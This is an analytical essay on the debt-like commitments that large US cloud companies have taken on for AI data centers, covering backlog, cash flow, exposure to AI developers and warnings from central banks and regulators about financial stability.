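US hyperscalers issued $115 billion of debt in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $70 billion in all of 2025, according to S&P figures in The DESK. A wider S&P count that included Nvidia and other related companies had reached $225 billion of bonds by late July and was on pace for $400 billion by the end of the year. Axios reported that Nikkei's five companies had raised nearly $302 billion by 22 July through both debt and new shares.

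Ma reported that S&P had noted hyperscalers were paying a higher premium over risk-free bonds and that buyers were "growing leery" of their rising debt. This is less reassuring than the flat credit spreads Lebowitz described. Both accounts can be right if Oracle caused much of the rise, or if the companies had to offer higher yields on new bonds than investors were earning on old ones.

The Nikkei article had no clear effect on prices. Oracle's CDS reached a record around the time it appeared, but Axios linked the rise to cheap open-source AI models from China, which could make renting out computing power less profitable. Alphabet also reported its first quarter of negative free cash flow since it went public in 2004, and Treasury yields were rising. These events would make any reaction to Nikkei's estimate hard to detect.

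Prices moved much more in October. Oracle's CDS spread rose 26 basis points in a day to 288, and spreads for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia also set records, Reuters reported. CoreWeave's shares fell 15% the same day. Reuters' *Why are credit default swaps unnerving AI investors?* (2026) attributes the wider fall in AI stocks to rising interest rates, inflation and doubts about whether data centers would pay off. None of the companies had defaulted or signaled that it might.

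### Have investors already priced in the notes?

Lebowitz argues in Real Investment Advice that Nikkei's estimate should not change anyone's view of the companies' credit. He reasons that bond investors "are not stupid", so bond prices already reflect commitments that the companies disclose in their filings.

There is good evidence that professional investors knew about the commitments. Moody's had counted the leases in February. *Investor sentiment toward hyperscalers and data center infrastructure remains constructive but cautious* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that investors who met with S&P were "closely examining" leases and guarantees that ordinary debt ratios might miss. The evidence is clearest for Oracle, because S&P's downgrade report contained both parts of Nikkei's $273 billion figure before Nikkei published it.

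But the totals alone don't measure the risk, because the companies don't publish most of their cancellation terms and the totals can change suddenly, as Alphabet's did between its March and June filings. S&P, which follows Oracle closely, underestimated the company's next year of capital spending by at least $30 billion. The August calm that Lebowitz described didn't last, although the October records for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta were still low.

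Five-year CDS also cover only the early years of these commitments. A contract bought in October 2026 expires in 2031, while some of Meta's leases don't start until 2036. Long-term bonds are a better guide to the later years.

Even an accurate credit spread measures only the risk to lenders. If Meta had to write off $100 billion of unneeded data centers, it would lose about two-fifths of its equity, which would hurt its shareholders badly. But it generates about $128 billion of cash a year from operations and had $83.7 billion of long-term debt in June, so it could probably still repay its bonds. Lebowitz acknowledges that poor AI investments could hurt the share price while leaving the company enough cash to pay its lenders.

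## Whether future revenue covers the commitments

The companies' main defense is that customers have already signed up for much of the new capacity. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon had about $1.45 trillion of backlog at the end of March 2026. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon Web Services (AWS), said Amazon's spending was "not speculative".

At the time, the three companies' backlog was about one and a half times their $957 billion of commitments in Nikkei's count, which supported him. Since then, their commitments have grown much faster than their backlog.

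### Backlog since March

| Company | Backlog, March 2026 | Latest backlog | Latest commitments | Latest backlog ÷ commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $627 billion | $677 billion (September) | About $640 billion | 1.1 |
| Alphabet | $462 billion | $568 billion (September) | $1,055 billion | 0.5 |
| Amazon | About $360 billion | March figure used | $419 billion | 0.9 |
| Oracle | Not in Nikkei's figure | $638 billion (May) | About $273 billion (May) | 2.3 |
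| Meta | None reported | None reported | $810 billion | None |

Microsoft's backlog figures come from its *Investor Metrics* and its latest earnings release, *FY27 Q1*. Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) gives Google Cloud's backlog as "over $460 billion" in March, and Rijo takes the September figure from Alphabet's filing. Amazon's $360 billion is Nikkei's total minus the other two companies' figures. It has probably risen since, because AWS had only $200 billion in September 2025 (S&P Global, 2025).

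On these figures, the three companies' backlog is now about $1.6 trillion, or three-quarters of their $2.1 trillion of commitments. Amazon's backlog would have to be about $870 billion to close the gap. The fall in the ratio of backlog to commitments since March is somewhat exaggerated, because the July count used an old figure for Microsoft's purchases. With a newer figure, the March ratio would have been nearer 1.4 than 1.5.

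Alphabet caused most of the change. Its backlog rose by $106 billion in six months while its commitments rose by $647 billion. But it also buys servers for search, YouTube and its own AI models, and never expected cloud customers alone to pay for them. Meta, which has no comparable backlog, relies on advertising.

The ratio is a poor guide to which company is safest, because Oracle has by far the highest ratio and the weakest credit rating.

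### Why backlog does not cancel the commitments

Backlog is revenue before costs. Suppose a cloud company signs a $100 billion contract with a customer and commits $90 billion to chips and rent to serve it. Its backlog exceeds its commitments, but if power, staff and other costs add another $20 billion, it loses $10 billion. Leung, who objected to calling the commitments debt, also argued that backlog doesn't cancel the risk.

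So far, cloud computing has been profitable. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Google Cloud's profit margin widened to 36.2% in the third quarter. Microsoft's cloud business kept 65% of its revenue in the June quarter after the direct costs of providing the service, down from 68% a year earlier. Those costs already include rent and depreciation on the data centers in use, so subtracting rent and depreciation again would count them twice.

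The margins don't yet include the cost of equipment that isn't running. Sean found that Alphabet had $145.3 billion of assets still under construction or assembly in September. Depreciation on them starts only when they are ready for use. If they all lasted six years, they would add about $24 billion of depreciation a year, compared with the $22.0 billion that Alphabet recorded in the first nine months of 2026. The real addition will be smaller because some of the assets are buildings, which last much longer than servers.

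The dates don't match well either. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that its backlog had an average duration of 2.3 years and that it would recognize about 30% as revenue within twelve months:

$678 billion × 0.30 ≈ $203 billion

That is more than the roughly $161 billion of commitments due in the same period. The mismatch between revenue and commitments comes later, because some of Microsoft's leases run for 20 years and the last don't start until the 2030s.

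An analyst raised a version of this problem in January, when the average was 2.5 years and Microsoft was depreciating its hardware over six. Management replied that customers had already reserved most of the chips, often for their entire useful life, according to Statementdog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese transcript and summary of the call. That is a good answer for the chips, but not for a building that Microsoft must rent for three times as long as the chips last.

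### How much depends on OpenAI and Anthropic

In January, OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's backlog, or about $281 billion. Its share has fallen since. Microsoft's backlog excluding OpenAI grew 25% in the year to June 2026, from no more than $368 billion, so it was at most $460 billion by then. OpenAI's part was therefore at least:

$678 billion − $460 billion = $218 billion, or 32%

It was probably no more than about 41%, because all of the growth in the latest quarter came from customers other than the leading AI developers.

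Oracle depends on OpenAI more heavily. S&P attributed roughly half of Oracle's backlog, or about $320 billion, to OpenAI. Alphabet's largest known exposure is to Anthropic. Tech Jack Solutions' *Anthropic May Account for 40% of Alphabet's $462B Cloud Backlog* cites reports that Anthropic had committed $200 billion to Google Cloud. If all of it was still in the backlog in September, it made up about 35% of the total.

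These contracts total between $740 billion and $800 billion, excluding anything the two AI developers have promised Amazon. That is about a third of the four companies' $2.24 trillion backlog.

It is uncertain how much of this either developer can pay from its own revenue. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the September quarter, more than Xbox or search advertising did. At that rate, OpenAI would pay Microsoft $40 billion a year. If Oracle's contract for more than $30 billion a year from fiscal 2028 is also with OpenAI, as seems likely, OpenAI will owe the two companies at least $70 billion a year. It would need that much revenue before paying its staff or any other supplier. Credit agencies didn't expect OpenAI to make a profit until later in the decade, according to City AM, so investors may have to cover part of these payments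 until then.

Anthropic's $200 billion commitment would come to $40 billion a year if paid evenly over five years. Alphabet has given guarantees on data centers serving Anthropic, which suggests that lenders, too, are unsure how much Anthropic can pay by itself.

There is no sign yet that OpenAI is falling behind on its payments to Microsoft. The amount it owed rose from $6 billion in June to $7.2 billion in September, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026), a German article produced with AI assistance. At $10 billion of quarterly revenue, that is about 66 days of sales, which is not unusual for a large business customer.

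Microsoft could also survive a default by OpenAI better than Oracle could. OpenAI provided only 11% of Microsoft's total revenue in the September quarter, and nearly 90% of Microsoft's cloud revenue in fiscal 2026 came from customers other than the leading AI developers. Microsoft's AI business is dangerously dependent on OpenAI, according to Corden (2026) in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, and losing OpenAI would badly damage that business. But Microsoft could still pay its landlords. Oracle has negative free cash flow and half its backlog at stake, so it might have to borrow to pay its own.

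### When a supplier funds its own customer

Some of the money behind the backlog comes from the companies that are selling the computing power. Microsoft and OpenAI are the best-documented case.

Microsoft promised OpenAI $13 billion of funding and had paid $11.6 billion of it by September 2025, according to the financial news site Parameter. The next month, under a new agreement, OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Microsoft orders chips and leases buildings to provide those services, which adds to its commitments. OpenAI pays Microsoft for the services, and some of that money may have come from Microsoft's investment.

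Microsoft's own funding can explain only a small part of these sales, though. The $13 billion it had promised to invest in total is about 5% of the $250 billion. In fiscal 2026 alone, Microsoft earned $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI, nearly twice what it had promised. The rest of OpenAI's money came from its customers or other investors.

Other investors can have the same conflict. City AM reports that the chip maker Nvidia has bought stakes in companies that used the money to buy its hardware. Alphabet's backlog includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, its venture with Blackstone. The contract is only 3% of the backlog, but Alphabet part-owns Crux and has promised to guarantee some of its rent.

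An order of this kind is weaker evidence of demand than one from a bank that pays for computing out of its profits. If investors stopped funding AI developers, a cloud company could lose a customer and see its stake in that customer fall in value at the same time. In the June quarter, Microsoft instead recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its investment in Anthropic.

### Free cash flow

Backlog will bring in money later, but the companies are spending now. Most of them already spend more than their businesses generate.

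| Company | Free cash flow | What has happened since, or what the company expects |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $19.6 billion in the June quarter | Expects to stay positive in fiscal 2027 |
| Alphabet | –$5.9 billion in the June quarter | –$9.1 billion in the September quarter |
| Amazon | Negative in the June quarter | No later figure |
| Meta | $0.8 billion in the June quarter | Negative by late October |
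| Oracle | –$5 billion in the quarter to August | Expects to turn positive in 2028 |

The news about Meta and Oracle comes from Stanciuc. Oracle gave its forecast in late October. Oracle has little room for delays, because S&P's investment-grade rating of the company assumes positive free cash flow by fiscal 2029, which starts in June 2028.

Morgan Stanley expects the shortfall to widen. In August it forecast that the largest AI companies would spend more than $1.2 trillion on capital projects in 2027, against about $1 trillion of cash flow, 金融界 reported. The hyperscalers were investing more than 40% of their sales in AI. An analyst at Hargreaves Lansdown had told City AM that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would generate more cash than they spent on capital projects in 2026, with nearly $700 billion from operations and just over $600 billion of spending.

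金融界 doesn't make clear whether the 2027 forecast covers only the five hyperscalers or also Nvidia and Broadcom, which Morgan Stanley included in its count of commitments. If it covers all seven, the hyperscalers' own gap is probably wider than $200 billion, because the two chip makers generate a lot of cash and build few data centers.

A gap of $200 billion is large but manageable. The five companies raised nearly $302 billion from bonds and shares in less than seven months of 2026. Alphabet's free cash flow was –$15.0 billion over two quarters, but the $84.8 billion of equity funding it announced in June far exceeds that shortfall. The companies are also choosing to invest this much, and their existing businesses still make money.

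But the companies have less choice each time they sign a contract. Morgan Stanley warned that as borrowing replaces the companies' own cash, the returns on their projects will depend more on what outside investors charge. A company that needs new money every quarter can't ignore a bad month in the bond market the way it could if it paid for its data centers from profits.

### A stress case for Alphabet

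Alphabet has $213.4 billion of purchase commitments due between October 2026 and September 2027. Whether it can pay them from its own business depends partly on how fast its revenue grows. In the third quarter, revenue was $127.6 billion, 25% more than a year earlier. Cash from operations was the sum of free cash flow and capital expenditure:

–$9.1 billion + $51.4 billion = $42.3 billion, or 33% of revenue

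The example below starts from that quarter's annualized revenue of $510 billion. Revenue then grows steadily by either 25% or 12.5% over the next twelve months, so the year's total is about half that percentage above $510 billion. At 25% growth, Alphabet keeps turning 33% of revenue into cash. At 12.5% growth, its operating costs are the same as at 25%, so every dollar of lost revenue is also a dollar of lost cash.

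| October 2026 to September 2027 | Revenue grows 25% | Revenue grows 12.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $574 billion | $542 billion |
| Cash from operations | $190 billion | $158 billion |
| Purchase commitments due | $213 billion | $213 billion |
| Shortfall if Alphabet pays only for these commitments | $23 billion | $55 billion |
| Planned capital expenditure | $293 billion | $293 billion |
| Shortfall if Alphabet keeps to its plans | $103 billion | $135 billion |

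The planned spending is the $68 billion that remained of Alphabet's $200 billion forecast for 2026, plus three-quarters of the $300 billion it expects to spend in 2027.

Alphabet would have a shortfall even with 25% growth. If revenue growth halved, it could cancel about $80 billion of planned spending it had not yet committed to, but would still be $55 billion short. The true shortfall would be smaller, because some of the $213 billion is for energy, content and goods for resale, and those costs are already deducted in calculating cash from operations.

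Alphabet could still cover the worst case in the table with the $242.5 billion of cash and securities it had in June, and it would have more than $100 billion left. One year of slow growth would force it to use its savings or raise more money, but would not bring it close to default.

A second slow year, with growth still at 12.5%, would be harder. Alphabet would generate about $202 billion if it had brought its costs back into line with revenue, but only about $130 billion if it had not. Its existing purchase commitments after September 2027 average up to $167 billion a year until the end of 2031, and it will have signed more by then. Whether Alphabet could cover them would depend largely on how quickly it could cut other costs.

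Losing a single customer could reduce Alphabet's revenue by as much as halving its growth would. In the example, halving growth reduces revenue by $32 billion in the first year. Losing Anthropic would reduce it by $40 billion a year if Anthropic's $200 billion commitment is spread over five years, although Alphabet could offer the freed capacity to other customers.

Meta has less financial leeway than Alphabet. Its purchases due in 2027 nearly equal a year of its cash from operations, and its reserves are much smaller than Alphabet's.

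### Whether customers want the capacity

Computing power is scarce for now. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said in July that demand still exceeded supply and pointed to prices in the spot market, where customers rent chips at short notice. Microsoft had added a gigawatt of data center capacity in three months. When it also got more work out of its existing machines, it quickly sold the extra capacity. Azure's growth has since risen from 43% in the June quarter to 48% in the September quarter.

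Google Cloud has grown even faster, more than doubling its revenue to $30.7 billion in the third quarter. Its backlog had reached $514 billion by the middle of the year, up 385% in twelve months, according to the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz. Alphabet's shares still fell more than 11% after its third-quarter results. In a note that Gerut quotes, the analyst Luke Lango wrote that the problem was how Alphabet would pay for its data centers, not whether customers wanted them.

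Cloud companies can also still rent out older chips such as Nvidia's A100, which is about six years old, the Hargreaves Lansdown analyst told City AM. This is some of the best evidence in the companies' favor, because critics often argue that AI chips will lose their value within a few years. But old chips may be easy to rent mainly because new ones are scarce. If supply catches up with demand, customers will probably drop the old chips first.

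High demand in 2026 is also limited evidence of demand in 2030. Some of the current demand comes from AI developers spending investors' money. Lenders have financed the data centers on the assumption that demand will last 20 years, far longer than most customer contracts. The research firm Gartner expected worldwide AI spending to rise 44% in 2026 to $2.52 trillion, but it has warned that much of the spending may never pay off, Stanciuc reports. If Gartner is right, the companies will have to write down the value of their data centers and chips. A write-down would reduce their profits and equity, but they would still owe the same rent.

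Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, acknowledged on the July call that a downturn was possible. He said people in the industry were reading about 1873, when a boom in US railroad building ended in a financial panic. He expected "ups and downs" but thought the long-term shift to AI was clear.

Roughly two-thirds of Microsoft's capital expenditure in the June quarter went on short-lived equipment, mostly processors. Hood has said Microsoft could slow its processor purchases, and she said on the same call that it could also delay much of its own construction. Neither step would release Microsoft from the $329.1 billion of leases it had already signed by June.

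## What central banks and rule-makers have said

If demand for AI fell, the five companies could cut some of their spending, but many of their landlords and suppliers have already borrowed money in reliance on contracts with them. Central banks have therefore looked at who lent that money as well as whether the companies can pay.

### "Shadow borrowing"

Nikkei drew on a short box in the BIS quarterly review from March 2026. In it, BIS economists used data on the big US technology companies' capital expenditure, bond sales and CDS spreads. Most of the bonds matured in more than five years, so the companies would not have to refinance them soon. CDS spreads had risen, especially for companies with lower credit ratings.

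The paper describes off-balance-sheet financing but doesn't estimate its size. The usual arrangement closely resembles Meta's Hyperion deal, though the technology company may reserve computing capacity instead of leasing the building. The paper calls this "shadow borrowing" because the obligations resemble debt but mostly stay off the company's balance sheet.

Shadow borrowing overlaps only partly with Nikkei's "hidden debt". It arises from the kind of vehicle whose debt Nikkei left out, and it doesn't include ordinary server orders.

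Nikkei also linked the BIS to a fear that stalled data center projects could unsettle markets, but the box doesn't mention stalled projects. It describes three ways trouble could spread: a vehicle might struggle to refinance its debt, private lenders might pull back in a downturn, or investors might call on a technology company's guarantee. Banks could suffer because they provide credit lines to the vehicles. A stalled project could plausibly start any of these, but the box doesn't estimate how likely that is or how much it would cost.

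Two months earlier, BIS's *Financing the AI boom* (2026) had judged the risks to financial stability to be moderate. It also warned that the boom depended on AI companies meeting high earnings expectations.

### How others borrow against a hyperscaler's promise

Morgan Stanley described a chain in which a developer borrows against a hyperscaler's signed lease to build the data center, and a supplier can borrow against a large order to expand its factory. In August, for example, 9fin reported that the developer QTS was about to raise money for Microsoft's latest site.

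Lenders rely on the hyperscaler's good credit, but they must judge what the asset will be worth if the contract fails. Todd Castagno, who co-wrote the Morgan Stanley analysis, told Axios that this was like financing a new car market without knowing what a car could do or what it would be worth in five years.

Suppose a developer needs $10 billion to build a data center that a hyperscaler has leased for 15 years. The developer puts in $2 billion, borrows $2 billion from a private credit fund and sells $6 billion of bonds to life insurers, who have first claim on the building. Costs exceed the budget, the developer runs out of money before finishing the building, and a buyer pays $5 billion for the site.

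| Investor | Money put in | Money recovered | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $2 billion | None | $2 billion |
| Private credit fund | $2 billion | None | $2 billion |
| Life insurers | $6 billion | $5 billion | $1 billion |
| Total | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |

The hyperscaler owes no rent because it has not received the building. It might still choose to pay to finish the work, especially if it has chips on order and nowhere else to put them.

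The fund's loss could affect other projects. If the fund had borrowed half of its $2 billion from a bank, it would still owe the bank $1 billion. It might have to sell other loans or stop making new ones, and a developer whose site was on schedule could struggle to refinance. The insurers might demand higher interest on the next data center bond.

If private lenders pulled back, the hyperscalers might sell more bonds in their own names. An ECB blog post, reported by Arise News, warned that growing debt sales by US technology companies could raise borrowing costs for other companies and for governments, because investors can buy only so much new debt. The post doesn't necessarily reflect the ECB's official position.

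What the hyperscaler owes depends on what goes wrong:

| Event | Who loses first | What the hyperscaler still owes |
|---|---|---|
| The developer fails before handover | The developer, then its riskier lenders | Usually no rent |
| The developer fails after handover | The developer, though rent protects its lenders | The full rent, to whoever takes over the building |
| The hyperscaler leaves after a short lease and the building has lost value | The hyperscaler, if it gave a residual value guarantee | The shortfall below the agreed threshold |
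| A tenant whose rent the hyperscaler guaranteed defaults | The hyperscaler | The tenant's rent, up to the guaranteed maximum |
| A supplier fails to deliver | The supplier and its lenders | Nothing for the missing goods, though it may lose a deposit |
| The hyperscaler refuses goods under a take-or-pay contract | The hyperscaler | The minimum payment or a termination fee |

Every lease Nikkei counted was for space that had not yet been handed over. Unless a hyperscaler had also guaranteed the construction debt, the developers and their lenders bore most of the risk of a failed project. That risk moves to the hyperscaler as the buildings open, because it then owes rent even if it does not need the space.

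### The Federal Reserve's count

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, became more concerned about this borrowing during 2026. In February its staff economists weren't especially worried about technology companies' debt, according to *Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt* (Ma, 2026). In November the Fed's Financial Stability Report included a separate section on data center financing, which none of the previous five editions had.

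Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that the Fed counted more than $1 trillion of leases that had not started and more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees. The figures cover Nikkei's five companies plus Nvidia and Broadcom, as of June. Morgan Stanley had reached almost the same total for the same seven companies. The Fed cautioned that the commitments are undiscounted and "not directly comparable" with debt. Nikkei should have included the same caution with its headline comparison.

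In a speech in Milan, *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (2026), Fed governor Michael Barr described the $3 trillion as a potential maximum. He expected the seven companies' recorded debt to pass $800 billion by the end of the year, but EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that it had already done so by June. Barr's timing fits better with Morgan Stanley's figure of $770 billion, which included leases that had started.

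The Fed mainly adds information about the lenders to the earlier counts. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private credit vehicles hold the riskier parts of the debt that developers raise against hyperscalers' leases. The private credit vehicles include business development companies, which are funds that lend mostly to smaller businesses.

The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to the sector. That figure is the amount at stake, not a forecast of losses, and it includes loans to borrowers as different as Microsoft, an electric utility and a vehicle with a single unfinished data center.

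By October 2026, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing that year, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Such debt made up about 31% of bonds sold by investment-grade companies outside finance, up from less than 6%. The Fed could not measure the full amount because many private loans are not publicly disclosed.

The Fed still judged several related risks to be contained. Business and household debt was moderate overall, and banks were sound, with capital near record levels, according to a Chinese summary by Yicai. The large cloud companies' strong cash flow had also limited their need to borrow, at least until 2026. But the Fed thought the companies could be far more exposed to a downturn than their recorded liabilities suggest. For instance, chip makers often guarantee the resale value of chips that their customers use as collateral.

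The Fed surveyed 23 market contacts in September and October, and 87% named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in May. The sample was small, and the answers covered high share prices and AI-driven cyberattacks as well as complex AI financing.

### Europe's warnings and the comparison with 2008

The European Central Bank (ECB) published a higher total five days after the Fed's report. It found more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments, also as of June, at the Fed's seven companies plus Anthropic, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*.

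Anthropic probably explains only part of the gap between $3 trillion and $4 trillion. Its largest commitment covered so far, the reported $200 billion for Google Cloud, is about a fifth of that gap. The rest must come from other Anthropic contracts or from differences in method. Including Anthropic also risks double counting, because Alphabet will use some of Anthropic's payments to buy the chips and rent the buildings that serve Anthropic.

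The ECB's most detailed analysis is a box by six of its staff, which appears under the name of Puga (2026), in *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability*. As Lichtenberg recounts, it lists five resemblances to the run-up to the 2008 financial crisis:

- Companies have obligations that work like debt but don't appear as debt.
- Suppliers finance their own customers, which inflates expected revenue.
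- Bond investors may not believe the credit ratings.
- Some loans last longer than the equipment they paid for.
- Leverage is building up outside the banks.

If earnings disappoint, the authors expect the debt behind the AI buildout to move gradually onto the companies' balance sheets, which would worsen their leverage and credit ratings. But most of the leases will go onto the balance sheets at handover regardless of earnings. Weak earnings would leave less profit to support those liabilities and make payments under guarantees more likely.

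Lichtenberg compares this outcome to Citigroup's decision in December 2007 to take $49 billion of assets from its off-balance-sheet vehicles onto its own balance sheet. Those vehicles relied heavily on short-term borrowing, and investors had stopped renewing it. With data centers, the process would probably be much slower, because much of the money comes from investors who can't demand it back at short notice.

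Slok (2026), in a paper for the ECB's annual forum, considers this a major advantage. Slok is chief economist at Apollo, an investment firm with a large private credit business, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. He writes that a pension fund with obligations due in 20 years is a better lender for a 20-year data center than a bank whose depositors can withdraw their money overnight. He also cites research finding that insurers tend to steady markets in a downturn.

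His argument is persuasive for the buildings but weaker for the chips inside them, which may last only four to six years. Some of the lenders are also less patient than pension funds. According to Yicai's summary of the Fed's report, investors have been withdrawing more from business development companies than they put in, and the funds have limited withdrawals. These limits prevent a sudden sale of loans but leave the funds with little money for new projects. On this evidence, a long period of tight lending is more likely than a sudden collapse like the one in 2008.

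The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says banks have no material direct exposure to a fall in AI-related assets, though losses could reach them through their links with other financial firms. Ara (2026) reported that the ECB had warned in May that Europe's financial system could be at risk if its exposure to North American private credit firms grew.

The Bank of England's Financial Stability Report in July also warned that AI companies' debts could become a source of stress if expected earnings didn't appear, and that limited transparency could make a market disruption worse, according to Hedgeweek. An earlier Bank research note, from October 2025, found that a fall in AI share prices would not necessarily do severe damage, but that more debt financing would make the consequences worse, according to MLex's *More debt financing for AI infrastructure could test financial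 stability, BOE warns* (2025).

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has been concerned mainly about borrowing at more than one stage. Tobias Adrian, who runs its capital markets department, told the ECB's forum that "there's leverage by the borrowers and there's leverage by the investors", ChannelNews reported. In the example above, the developer borrowed from a fund that had borrowed from a bank. The IMF had also warned in April that the war in the Middle East could tighten funding for private credit and AI borrowers, according to The New Arab's *IMF warns Middle East war driving up financial stability risks*. A shock from outside the industry could therefore cause trouble even if demand for AI held up.

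### The table the SEC dropped

The SEC introduced a standard table of contractual obligations in 2003, after Enron collapsed. Companies had to list their debt, leases, purchase obligations and other long-term liabilities in each annual report and show when payments were due. The SEC removed the requirement in November 2020, and companies now discuss their "material cash requirements" in their own way, as MBI Deep Dives explains.

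The SEC wanted companies to focus on what mattered to their business instead of filling in a fixed form. It also considered much of the table redundant, since the notes to the accounts already covered debt and leases. That reasoning applied less well to purchase obligations, because the accounting rules require less detail about them. The SEC expected the new discussion of cash requirements to provide the missing detail.

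That was a reasonable decision when these commitments were small. Leung's total for the five companies was still only $206.3 billion in fiscal 2022. It is harder to defend now that the total is about $3.2 trillion and the companies publish such different information about payment dates:

| Company | What it publishes about timing |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Payments for each of the next several years, and a total for later years |
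| Microsoft | Payments due in the next fiscal year, and a total for later years |
| Alphabet | Purchases due within a year, and approximate end dates for the main types of contract |
| Meta | Purchases due in the current year and the next, but no payment dates for leases that have not started |
| Oracle | A range of start dates and lengths for its leases |

MBI Deep Dives could calculate that 83% of Amazon's commitments fall due after 2027, but it had no such figure for Alphabet or Meta.

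Restoring the table would take these companies little work. They already add up the contracts for their filings, and Amazon voluntarily publishes a full schedule. A small manufacturer would benefit less from the same work, so the SEC could limit the rule to companies whose commitments are large relative to their revenue or equity.

A more serious objection is that disclosing payment dates can help suppliers. A memory maker that knows how much a customer has already reserved for 2029 can guess how much more the customer needs and set its prices accordingly. Using broad categories would reduce that risk, which Amazon evidently considers tolerable. Construction delays would make some dates wrong, but an expected date that the company updates is still more useful than none.

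The Fed and the ECB, both with expert staff, published totals about $1 trillion apart for nearly the same companies and the same quarter. The case for leaving the rules alone is that the totals are already public and professional investors use them, but ordinary shareholders have little chance of doing better than the central banks. The table is worth restoring for the largest companies if it includes leases that have not yet commenced, lists guarantees separately, and requires every company to count contracts with variable amounts in the same way.

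It would not reveal who loses if a developer fails. That information is held by the developers, their financing vehicles and the private funds that lend to them, many of which publish no accounts. Barr warned that selloffs can be worse when "it is hard to know where risk resides". Regulators would need more information from the lenders to find out who bears the risk, whatever the hyperscalers disclose.
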